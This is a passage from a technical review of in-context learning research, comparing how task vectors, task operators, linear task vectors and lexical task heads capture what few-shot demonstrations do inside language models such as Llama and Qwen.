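With one to four demonstrations, using several vectors instead of one improved accuracy on bijection tasks by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points, which is similar to the variation between repeated runs. If the problem were only that one vector couldn't hold enough information for these tasks, five should have helped more. But the small gain doesn't rule out a limit on each vector, because all five could be ambiguous about the direction of the mapping in the same way.

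### Can the model tell which task it is?

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, attribute differences between tasks to how clearly the model represents them. They describe the early layers as an encoder that identifies the task and the later ones as a decoder that carries it out. In terms of probabilities,

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid S)\, dz$$

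where $S$ is the set of demonstrations and $z$ is the task. If $p(z \mid S)$ is spread over many tasks, the later layers don't have a clear task to apply.

They first trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 input dimensions, divided into four groups of four. Only one group affected the answer in each problem, so a model that can identify the group has to estimate only four weights instead of 16. Early in training, the hidden states for all the groups overlapped, and the model behaved as if any of the 16 dimensions might matter. The hidden states for one group then separated from the rest, and the model's error on that group fell abruptly.

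At this stage, patching in another group's average state increased the error only if the two groups had already separated. By the end of training, all four groups had separated, and patching in the average from any wrong group increased the error. The model had therefore learned to identify the groups at the same time as it learned to process them differently.

For language models, Han and colleagues defined a score called *task decodability*. They took 100 hidden states per task from the token just before the answer, at the layer where the tasks were easiest to distinguish. For each state, they found the ten nearest other states and guessed the task by majority vote. The score is the share of correct guesses:

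$$\text{TD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat z_i = z_i]$$

where $N$ is the total number of states, $z_i$ is the true task and $\hat z_i$ is the guess. If seven of a state's ten neighbours come from the same task as it does, the guess is correct.

The experiments used two families of six tasks. In the grammatical tasks, the model had to return the first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun in a text. In the bitwise tasks, it had to combine two five-digit binary numbers with AND, OR, XOR or one of their negations. Each family also had a "null" version with random answers, which brought the total to seven, so guessing among them would score about 0.14.

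In Llama-3.1-8B, nouns, pronouns, AND and OR formed distinct clusters with enough demonstrations, while adjectives, prepositions, XOR and its negation XNOR overlapped with the null prompts. Tasks with higher scores generally had higher accuracy, and the same pattern appeared in four other transformers and in Mamba 8B. In OLMo-7B, scores and accuracy rose together during pretraining.

Tasks with clearer clusters also responded more to patching. For nouns, verbs, AND and OR, patching in the average state for the correct task improved performance by up to about 14%, and patching in the null average reduced it by up to about 15%. For adjectives, prepositions, XOR and XNOR, the changes were about 2% and 6%, respectively. This makes sense if patching in the XOR average gives the model little information beyond "these are binary numbers".

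But the correlation with accuracy doesn't show that poor encoding causes the failures, because poor execution could also cause poor encoding. A model that can't compute XOR may be unable to recognise it in examples. Clear encoding also isn't always necessary. Han and colleagues trained another model on several families of regression problem, and it did well on most of them even though the hidden states for those families overlapped. Removing attention heads one at a time showed that the successful families depended on many of the same heads. One algorithm could solve them all, so the model didn't have to distinguish between them.

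### Fine-tuning the early or late layers

If poor encoding is the main problem, training the early layers should help more than training the late ones. Han and colleagues fine-tuned either the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B or the last ten. They also tried a prompting method designed to make the task easier to infer. They measured accuracy on ordinary prompts with four demonstrations, without patching.

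| Change | Grammar: decodability | Grammar: accuracy | Bitwise: decodability | Bitwise: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Fine-tune first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Fine-tune last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Prompting | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the early layers gave higher accuracy, by 35.5 percentage points on grammar tasks and 23.9 on bitwise tasks. Fine-tuning the late layers could not change decodability, because the researchers measured it in the middle layers, which come before the ones they trained.

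The results also show that encoding isn't the only limit on accuracy. Late fine-tuning improved bitwise accuracy by 40 points without changing the encoding. On grammar, prompting made the task almost perfectly decodable but improved accuracy by only nine points. There, the model could apparently distinguish "find the first adjective" from the other tasks but still fail to find the adjective.

Some of the advantage of fine-tuning the early layers may come from better execution of the task rather than better inference of it. Changing these layers changes the input to every later layer, and could make execution easier, for instance by marking each word's part of speech more clearly. The comparison therefore supports the encoder-decoder account but doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

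### Tasks with several parts

Many of the failures in QuiteAFew were on tasks that the model did well with a full prompt. If the model had encoded these tasks poorly, it should have struggled with the full prompt too. In Qwen-3-8B, the tasks on which patching succeeded were single transformations, such as turning a statement into a question. The tasks on which patching failed but demonstrations worked well involved several steps, such as sorting a list or classifying several items. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate vector for each step.

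They tested this in Llama-3-8B by asking for three facts from a description of a car, in a format such as {"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}. One prompt contained seven demonstrations. Another contained only a new description, and as the model wrote its answer, the researchers patched in hidden states from the answer in the last demonstration, one token at a time.

They then measured the average probability of the correct next token across 100 cases with no patching, with one ordinary task vector patched in at the arrow, and with a state patched in from the matching token in the demonstration.

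| Next token | No patch | One vector at the arrow | State from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow had almost no effect, while the states from matching tokens greatly increased every probability. The results for the names are weaker evidence because the names never change. A state saved just before "color" may already contain that word, so patching it could simply copy the answer.

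Simple copying can't explain the results for the values. In one case, the demonstration's car was green and the new one was gray. Patching in the state at the punctuation after "color" made the model write "gray", so that state must have encoded the task of finding the car's color. The punctuation after "city" and "model" was identical, but patching in the states from those positions didn't produce the color, so each state was specific to its own part of the task.

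The comparison favours the separate vectors because they act where the experimenters measure the next token, while a vector at the arrow has to influence tokens much further on. The result shows that the ordinary task vector is not enough for this task, but it doesn't show that no single vector could be. The result also comes from one artificial task, so we don't know how many failures in QuiteAFew have the same cause.

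A single vector can represent some combinations of tasks. *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models* (Shi et al., 2026) reports that the vector for a complex visual task is approximately the sum of the vectors for its subtasks. Addition may work when all the parts apply to the same answer, such as translating a word into French and making it feminine. The car task needs its parts in a certain order, and a plain sum of the vectors for "give the color" and "give the city" doesn't specify which comes first.

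### Which explanation fits which failure?

Poor encoding best explains the failures on XOR and adjectives, since the model does poorly on these tasks even when given demonstrations. It can't fully explain the failure on letter case, because LLaMA 7B switches case perfectly with the full prompt. The model must have the necessary information somewhere, though perhaps not all of it in the hidden state that the researchers copied.

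The idea that a task has parts fits the car descriptions and lists of items, but not switching the case of a letter, because that answer is one token. The idea of a single blended demonstration explains that failure better. It may also apply to the string-length task, since one blended example can't show the cutoff between "short" and "long".

Some failures don't fit any of these explanations. For example, Pythia 2.8B's English-to-Spanish vector performed poorly in Hendel and colleagues' tests, even though each answer was a single token, the full prompt worked, and patching worked from Spanish to English. Reversing a one-to-one mapping doesn't change its rank, so the rank-one limit can't explain the difference.

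When an extracted vector fails on a task, training a vector for that task would help show whether the problem is the limit of a single vector or the extraction method. Yang and colleagues trained vectors that were far more accurate than extracted ones on simpler tasks, so an extracted vector's failure is weak evidence about what one vector can do. If a trained vector made LLaMA 7B switch case, that would show that the later layers can do the task from a single vector. In the car task, researchers could train one vector at the arrow to produce the whole answer. If it failed while separately trained vectors succeeded at each token, that would be much stronger evidence that the model needs the parts separately.

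### Task representations in reasoning models

Most of these experiments use models that answer immediately. Much less is known about task representations in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) studied such models in *ConceptARC at Scale*, using puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids. Each of the 1,600 puzzles they generated combines a *layout* (what is on the grid), a *selector* (which objects change) and an *action* (how they change). For example, a rule might be to recolor every object inside a rectangle.

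One study saved the hidden state at the end of the third example, before the test grid, and averaged it over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. This average resembles a task vector that contains no information about the query. The study then measured how often a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same action than to that of a puzzle with a different action, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

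In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure for actions rose from 61.6% at layer 0 to 73.4% at layer 39, compared with 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector at layer 39. The early layers mainly grouped puzzles by layout, while later ones grouped them more by action. Similar-looking grids don't seem to explain the grouping by action, since the figure for actions was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. Visual features alone gave about 60% in a similar comparison.

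To solve a puzzle, a model needs both the action, such as "recolor", and the selector, which determines which objects to recolor. The weak grouping by selector could mean that this state holds only part of the rule, or that selectors have a smaller effect on the distances. Patching could distinguish these possibilities, but Mondorf and colleagues didn't intervene on the states. They describe their evidence as correlational and suggest moving a state towards another cluster to see whether the model changes its action. We therefore don't know whether reasoning models use these representations when they work through a puzzle.

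The researchers also trained a much smaller model, VARC, which learns one embedding for each puzzle. When VARC solves a test grid, it receives that embedding instead of examples, so the embedding must identify the rule to apply. These embeddings grouped by action even more strongly, at 86.2%. VARC solved 17.6% of test grids with three training examples per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. One learned embedding can therefore be enough to select a rule with several components. But VARC's weights were trained on the same 1,600 puzzles, so much of each rule may be in the weights rather than the embedding.

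## Does an ordinary few-shot prompt work the way the patching experiments suggest?

A patched run and an ordinary few-shot run (one with demonstrations in the prompt) can reach the same answer in different ways. In the patched run, the task comes from one hidden state at the arrow after "Germany", and the model processes "Germany" itself exactly as in a bare prompt. In the ordinary run, the demonstrations can affect "Germany", the arrow and every token of the answer, at every layer.

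To compare the two runs, we need to know what demonstrations change inside the model. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derive this exactly for a single attention head. (This is Guangzhi Xiong, not the Xiong of the experiments on mixed prompts.)

### What demonstrations change in one attention head

A head gives each token $i$ that it can attend to a score $s_i$, and reads a vector $v_i$ from that token. Its output is the weighted average

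$$u = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{s_i}$$

Let $C$ be the set of demonstration tokens. If we mask them, the head averages over the remaining tokens only:

$$u' = \frac{1}{Z'}\sum_{i \notin C} e^{s_i} v_i, \qquad Z' = \sum_{i \notin C} e^{s_i}$$

Now split the first sum into demonstration tokens and the rest. The rest add up to $Z'u'$, so

$$u = \frac{Z'}{Z}\,u' + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i \in C} e^{s_i} v_i = w\,u' + b$$

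Here $w$ is the share of attention left for tokens outside the demonstrations, and $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore add $b$ to what the head reads and shrink the rest to a fraction $w$ of its original size.

Suppose a head at the final arrow attends to four tokens, and that the first number in each $v_i$ concerns the query and the second the task.

| Token | $e^{s_i}$ | Attention weight | Weight with demonstrations masked | $v_i$ |
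|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 3 | 0.3 | – | (0, 2) |
| "Tokyo" | 3 | 0.3 | – | (0, 2) |
| "Germany" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | (4, 0) |
| Final arrow | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | (0, 0) |

With the demonstrations masked, the head outputs $u'$ = (3, 0). It reads $b$ = (0, 1.2) from the demonstrations, and $w$ is 4/10. The full output is 0.4 × (3, 0) + (0, 1.2) = (1.2, 1.2).

If the query is "Peru", with the same scores but a vector of (−4, 0), then $u'$ is (−3, 0) and the full output is (−1.2, 1.2). The change that the demonstrations make is

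$$u - u' = b - (1-w)\,u'$$

which is (−1.8, 1.2) for "Germany" and (1.8, 1.2) for "Peru". No fixed vector equals both. The best compromise is their average, (0, 1.2), which is just $b$. Adding it to the masked outputs gives (3, 1.2) and (−3, 1.2), so the task part is right but the query part is 2.5 times too large.

This argument applies most directly to methods that add a vector, such as function vectors. Hendel and colleagues overwrite the hidden state instead, but this doesn't restore the scaling either, because every later head in the patched run has no demonstrations to attend to and therefore has $w = 1$ and $b = 0$.

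The identity is arithmetic and holds for any head and any choice of tokens to mask, so it doesn't favour one account of in-context learning over another. To learn something about the model, we have to measure $w$ and $b$.

### Replaying the scaling as well as the addition

Xiong and colleagues measured $w$ and $b$ for every head, layer and token after the demonstrations, using prompts with the same eight demonstrations and 32 different queries. They averaged both over the queries and applied $\bar w u' + \bar b$ in a run without demonstrations. They call these averages a *task operator*. Each fixed token around the query, such as "Output:", has its own values. The query tokens share one set, and the answer tokens share another.

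Reusing the exact values from the same prompt would have reproduced the ordinary run almost perfectly, because each layer would pass the same outputs to the next. The informative finding is that averages from other queries work nearly as well.

The table shows accuracy in percent for the two larger models. The translation task is English to French. The next three tasks use lists of 5 to 12 letters, which the model must capitalise, reverse or strip of repeats. GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, MATH500 has competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

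| Task | Qwen3-8B: bare prompt | Task vector | Task operator | With demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B: bare prompt | Task vector | Task operator | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 1.6 | 53.1 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Capitalise | 0.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | 0.0 | 9.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
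| Remove repeats | 0.0 | 9.4 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 75.8 | 80.1 |
| MATH500 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 50.6 | 61.2 | 27.6 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 28.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 21.2 | 22.7 | 33.3 | 34.9 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 26.3 |

The task vector does well at capitalising but fails almost completely at reversing a list, while the operator comes close to the full prompt on both. The smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, show the same contrast. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scores 81.1% with the task vector, 86.2% with the operator and 89.4% with the full prompt. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.2-3B are 59.1%, 67.8% and 70.0%. In both Llama models, demonstrations hardly help on MATH500 or GPQA-Diamond, so neither method has much to recover.

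The comparison isn't between equals. In Llama-3.1-8B, an operator stores about 132,000 numbers for each token position, and a task vector stores 4,096 in total. Size alone doesn't explain the operator's success, though. When the researchers kept only the additive part and refitted it, Qwen3-4B scored 0% on translation, plurals and all three list tasks. It also scored 0% on all five with only the scaling. (Both tests changed just the fixed tokens around the query, where the complete operator scores 67% on translation and 100% on capitalising.)

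In this replay, the additive part $b$ scores zero without the scaling, but that doesn't mean every fixed vector needs scaling. Hendel and colleagues' method also uses a fixed vector, and in the same model it scores 92% on capitalising and 44% on translation. Adding an average change at every layer may do damage that a single patch avoids, because each layer's error alters the input to the next.

### How much of the gain on reasoning is format?

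The results on the three reasoning benchmarks are harder to interpret. Xiong and colleagues scored whatever followed the phrase "The answer is", which ended every demonstration, and they stopped the model after 512 tokens. A model without demonstrations may solve the problem but get no credit because it words its answer differently or runs out of tokens. Qwen3-4B scored 17.7% on GPQA-Diamond without demonstrations, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often failed to give a scorable answer.

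One of their own experiments also suggests this. They extracted an operator from GSM8K and used it on the other two benchmarks. In Qwen3-4B, it scored 51.2% on MATH500, the same as MATH500's own operator, but 21.7% on GPQA-Diamond, against 33.3% for that benchmark's own operator. The researchers conclude that the operator captures a reusable component of step-by-step reasoning. But an operator that mostly carried the answer format could produce the same results, because GSM8K and MATH500 answers both end with a number or expression after "The answer is", while GPQA-Diamond answers need a letter in brackets.

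### Where the operator acts

To find the important sites (each a layer and a token), the researchers disabled the operator at one site at a time and measured how much less likely the model became to write its usual few-shot answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the important sites for capitalising were mostly at the fixed tokens around the query, in certain layers. For reversing, they were spread over the fixed tokens and the query's letters, with some in the answer. For removing repeats, they were mostly in the middle layers at the answer tokens.

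Restricting the operator to some kinds of token gave a similar picture in Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Fixed tokens only | Fixed and query tokens | Fixed and answer tokens | All three | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | 7.8 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| Remove repeats | 9.4 | 2.3 | 10.9 | 17.2 | 24.2 |
| GSM8K | 79.6 | 77.3 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 89.4 |

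A task vector acts at one fixed token, which is enough for capitalising, but reversing needs changes at the query and answer tokens together. In reversing, the demonstrations also change how the model reads the query, so the equation $f(x; A(S))$ is a poor fit if $A(S)$ must be a single hidden state at the end of the prompt.

Keeping only the top 1% of sites reduced accuracy to nearly zero for almost every model and list task. Keeping 20% preserved nearly all of the operator's accuracy on capitalising and reversing. Even capitalising therefore depends on many sites in the replay, although patching one hidden state can recover most of the task performance. In Qwen3-8B, the 20% version removed repeats more accurately (82.8%) than the full prompt did (76.6%), so a pruned operator can behave differently from the model's ordinary processing.

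Prompt format affects the task vector's accuracy more than the model's. Replacing "Input:" and "Output:" with an arrow hardly changed Qwen3-8B's translation accuracy with demonstrations (68.8% to 65.6%) or the operator's (67.2% to 62.5%), but the task vector's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 4.7%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same change raised the task vector's accuracy from 53.1% to 64.1%. If the final separator's state were always the main carrier of the task, its usefulness shouldn't vary this much while the model's own performance barely changes.

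Some of the measurements support the older account, however. At 81% of the combinations of layer, token and head, $w$ varied by less than 10% between queries, and at 92% the average cosine similarity between values of $b$ was above 0.9. When the researchers switched to eight new demonstrations, the average similarity of $b$ was still 0.81 to 0.95, depending on the model and task. The information the heads take from the demonstrations thus depends mostly on the task and only a little on the query, as Hendel and colleagues proposed for $\theta$, but it is spread over many heads and tokens. These are averages over all sites, though, including many that hardly affect the answer.

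### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Accuracy can hide a difference between two runs. Suppose that the full prompt gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and a patched run gives it 0.6. Both runs output "positive". *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* therefore measures the gap between the two distributions with the KL divergence, averaged over queries:

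$$d = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{c} p_{\text{demo}}(c \mid x)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(c \mid x)}{p_{\text{vector}}(c \mid x)}$$

where $c$ runs over the possible labels. In the example, $d$ is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the full prompt were certain of a label and the patched run gave it a probability of one half, $d$ would be log 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers first checked the measure on four classification datasets, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Within each of four existing extraction methods, sets of demonstrations that produced a smaller gap usually also produced higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6. This isn't surprising, since the full prompt usually produces the right answer, so a run that imitates it usually will too.

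The gap leaves out part of what a task vector does. The researchers count only the probabilities of the labels, rescaled to sum to one, so a run that puts nearly all its probability on a non-label word such as "the" can still have a gap of zero. The classification experiments separate recognising the label set from choosing between labels, and the gap measures only the choice.

### A vector computed from each query

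To reduce the gap, the researchers replaced the fixed vector with one that depends on the query. They took the last token's final-layer state from a bare prompt, $h_{\text{bare}}$, and from the same query with demonstrations, $h_{\text{demo}}$. They then looked for a matrix $W$ such that

$$h_{\text{demo}}(x) - h_{\text{bare}}(x) \approx W h_{\text{bare}}(x)$$

With the bare states of 256 unlabelled queries as the columns of $H$ and the observed changes as the columns of $Y$, ridge regression gives the answer in one step:

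$$W = Y H^\top (H H^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $W$ small. The researchers call $W h_{\text{bare}}(x)$ a *linear task vector*. This vector can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the 256 observed changes, with weights that depend on how the new query's state relates to the old ones. The method therefore uses records of how demonstrations changed the states of 256 other queries, which is far more information than a single summary of the task.

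The table shows average accuracy in percent over eight classification datasets, including the earlier four, with about 30 demonstrations.

| Model | Bare prompt | Task vector | Linear task vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 68.9 | 77.6 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7 | 75.5 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 60.4 | 65.8 | 71.2 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 59.2 | 69.4 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
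| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 70.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 |

The 9.2% improvement reported in the abstract is the largest of five leads over the best competing method, and it comes from LLaMA-2-13B. The smallest lead is 2.9 percentage points, and the average is 5.7. When every method could use the same 256 queries in Llama-3.1-8B, the lead fell from 4.7 points to 2.9. A competing method with tuned coefficients also did better in both LLaMA-2 models.

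In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared the linear map with a fixed vector, the average change over queries. The fixed vector left a gap of 0.694 and gave 55.7% accuracy, below the bare prompt's 63.5%. The linear map left a gap of 0.147 and gave 75.2%, and a small neural network did slightly better (0.132 and 77.7%). They conclude that a vector must depend on the query to approximate the effect of demonstrations.

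That conclusion holds for the final layer, where they made the comparison, because a fixed vector there can only push every query towards the same labels. After a patch in a middle layer, the remaining layers can still combine a fixed vector with the query. Hendel and colleagues used a fixed vector, and it outperformed the bare prompt in all five models.

A smaller gap also doesn't mean that a method reproduces the few-shot computation more closely. The linear task vector imitates few-shot outputs better than a mid-layer patch does, but its process is less like an ordinary few-shot run, because the vector enters only after the model has finished processing the query without any demonstrations.

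The method also works poorly for longer answers. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B solved 22.3% of problems without demonstrations and 49.7% with them. Correcting only the first token gave 20.4%, and correcting every token gave 28.6%. None of the variants matched the prompt with demonstrations on GSM8K, translation or summarisation.

### Do different prompts for one task share a representation?

If the model normally works from a representation of the task, two prompts for the same task should both produce it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:") with instructions ("The capital city of Japan is"). (This is Zhuonan Yang, not either of the earlier Yangs.)

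The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and looked for words that describe the task. One head in layer 16 produced "cities" whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples. The instruction contains the word "city" but the examples don't, so the head can't have copied it when given only examples. The researchers call heads like this *lexical task heads*. Across 17 tasks, on average 73% of these heads were the same for examples and instructions.

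The criterion for a lexical task head is loose: one of the head's top ten words must match a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts. The patching results are better evidence that the heads do similar work whether the prompt contains examples or instructions. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind, multiplied the average by a constant and patched the result into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from examples and from instructions raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not.

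These heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks they are a minor part of the mechanism. The experimenters also scaled up the heads' outputs, so the heads may contribute less than this when the model runs normally.

In unpatched runs, which are closer to ordinary use, prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that failed. As the researchers added examples, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active heads for 14 of the 17 tasks. They also tested prompts containing an ambiguous example. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the producer, Dodge. Prompts like this weakened the heads for "producer" and strengthened those for "country".

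By contrast, earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues found that instructions and examples produce function vectors through mostly different heads. The same few-shot prompt can therefore contain at least two kinds of task representation, one largely shared with instructions and one largely specific to examples. Patching either one into a bare prompt can make the model perform the task, but this doesn't show how much the model relies on that representation when both are present.

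### Parallel routes

Two studies of classification looked for such routes in ordinary few-shot runs. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho et al., 2024) describes a three-step circuit, mainly in Llama 3 70B. The model first encodes each input text at the separator before its label, then merges that encoding into the label token. At the last separator, it retrieves the labels whose texts resemble the query and copies them. This is close to the nearest-neighbour method, which doesn't need a summary of the task.

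Disabling these steps seriously damaged performance, so Cho and colleagues consider the circuit dominant. They also report bypass mechanisms, carried by the residual stream, that do the same tasks in parallel.

Their measurements of the first step show another difference between patched and ordinary runs. They tested how well the state at a separator encodes its text by checking whether texts with similar states were also similar according to a separate model built to measure text similarity. The encoding improved with more demonstrations before the text. Without demonstrations, the model encoded unusual texts worse than ordinary ones, but with eight demonstrations this gap disappeared. So in an ordinary run, the demonstrations help the model represent the query itself. A patch at the final separator replaces that improved encoding with one made for the dummy query, and the later layers have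 to read the real query again from tokens that had no demonstrations before them.

In the classification circuit that Gao and Gao traced, about 90 heads copy matching labels to the final arrow. The answer shifts when the query or one demonstration's sentence changes class, and cutting connections showed that 60% of this shift passes through those heads. Amplifying a few heads could not replace the others, because no single head adds much to the answer's score.

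A further hint comes from a graph-tracking experiment in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), where the average change that demonstrations make to the query's hidden states is nearly perpendicular to the task vector. However, the task vector is a whole hidden state, not a change in one, and it comes from the token just before the answer. Two such different quantities would often be nearly perpendicular anyway.

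### In defence of the single vector

Hendel and colleagues proposed their equation as an approximation and tested it on simple tasks with one-token answers. They never claimed that one vector captures everything a few-shot prompt does, so failures on list reversal and competition mathematics aren't evidence against their claim. Xiong and colleagues themselves describe fixed vectors as effective for simple tasks with clear mappings. In their experiments, the task vector scored 87–95% on capitalising in all four models, even though the answers were whole lists.

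Runs that keep the demonstrations in the prompt also support the task-vector account. When Hendel and colleagues patched in a vector for a conflicting task, the model mostly performed the vector's task, and context masking shows that later layers can often do without the demonstrations. The account can therefore identify the most important contribution even if it leaves out many small ones.

Translation is the hardest case for this defence, because it is a simple task and was among the original ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, the task vector scored 30.5%, the operator 68.0% and the full prompt 66.4%. But many French words take several tokens, and the 2023 tests excluded such words. With the arrow format, the same model's task vector also scored higher, at 53.9%. On a simple task, the quality of the approximation seems to depend on details that hardly affect the model's own accuracy.

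A more direct test would keep the demonstrations and remove the vector. The experimenter could replace the final separator's state at a middle layer with its average over many unrelated tasks, mask the demonstrations from that layer onwards, or do both. If the model still answers correctly after either change alone but fails after both, the separator normally holds a usable copy of the task, and the later layers can rebuild the task from the demonstrations. If the model answers correctly even after both, the task must also reach the answer through the query tokens.
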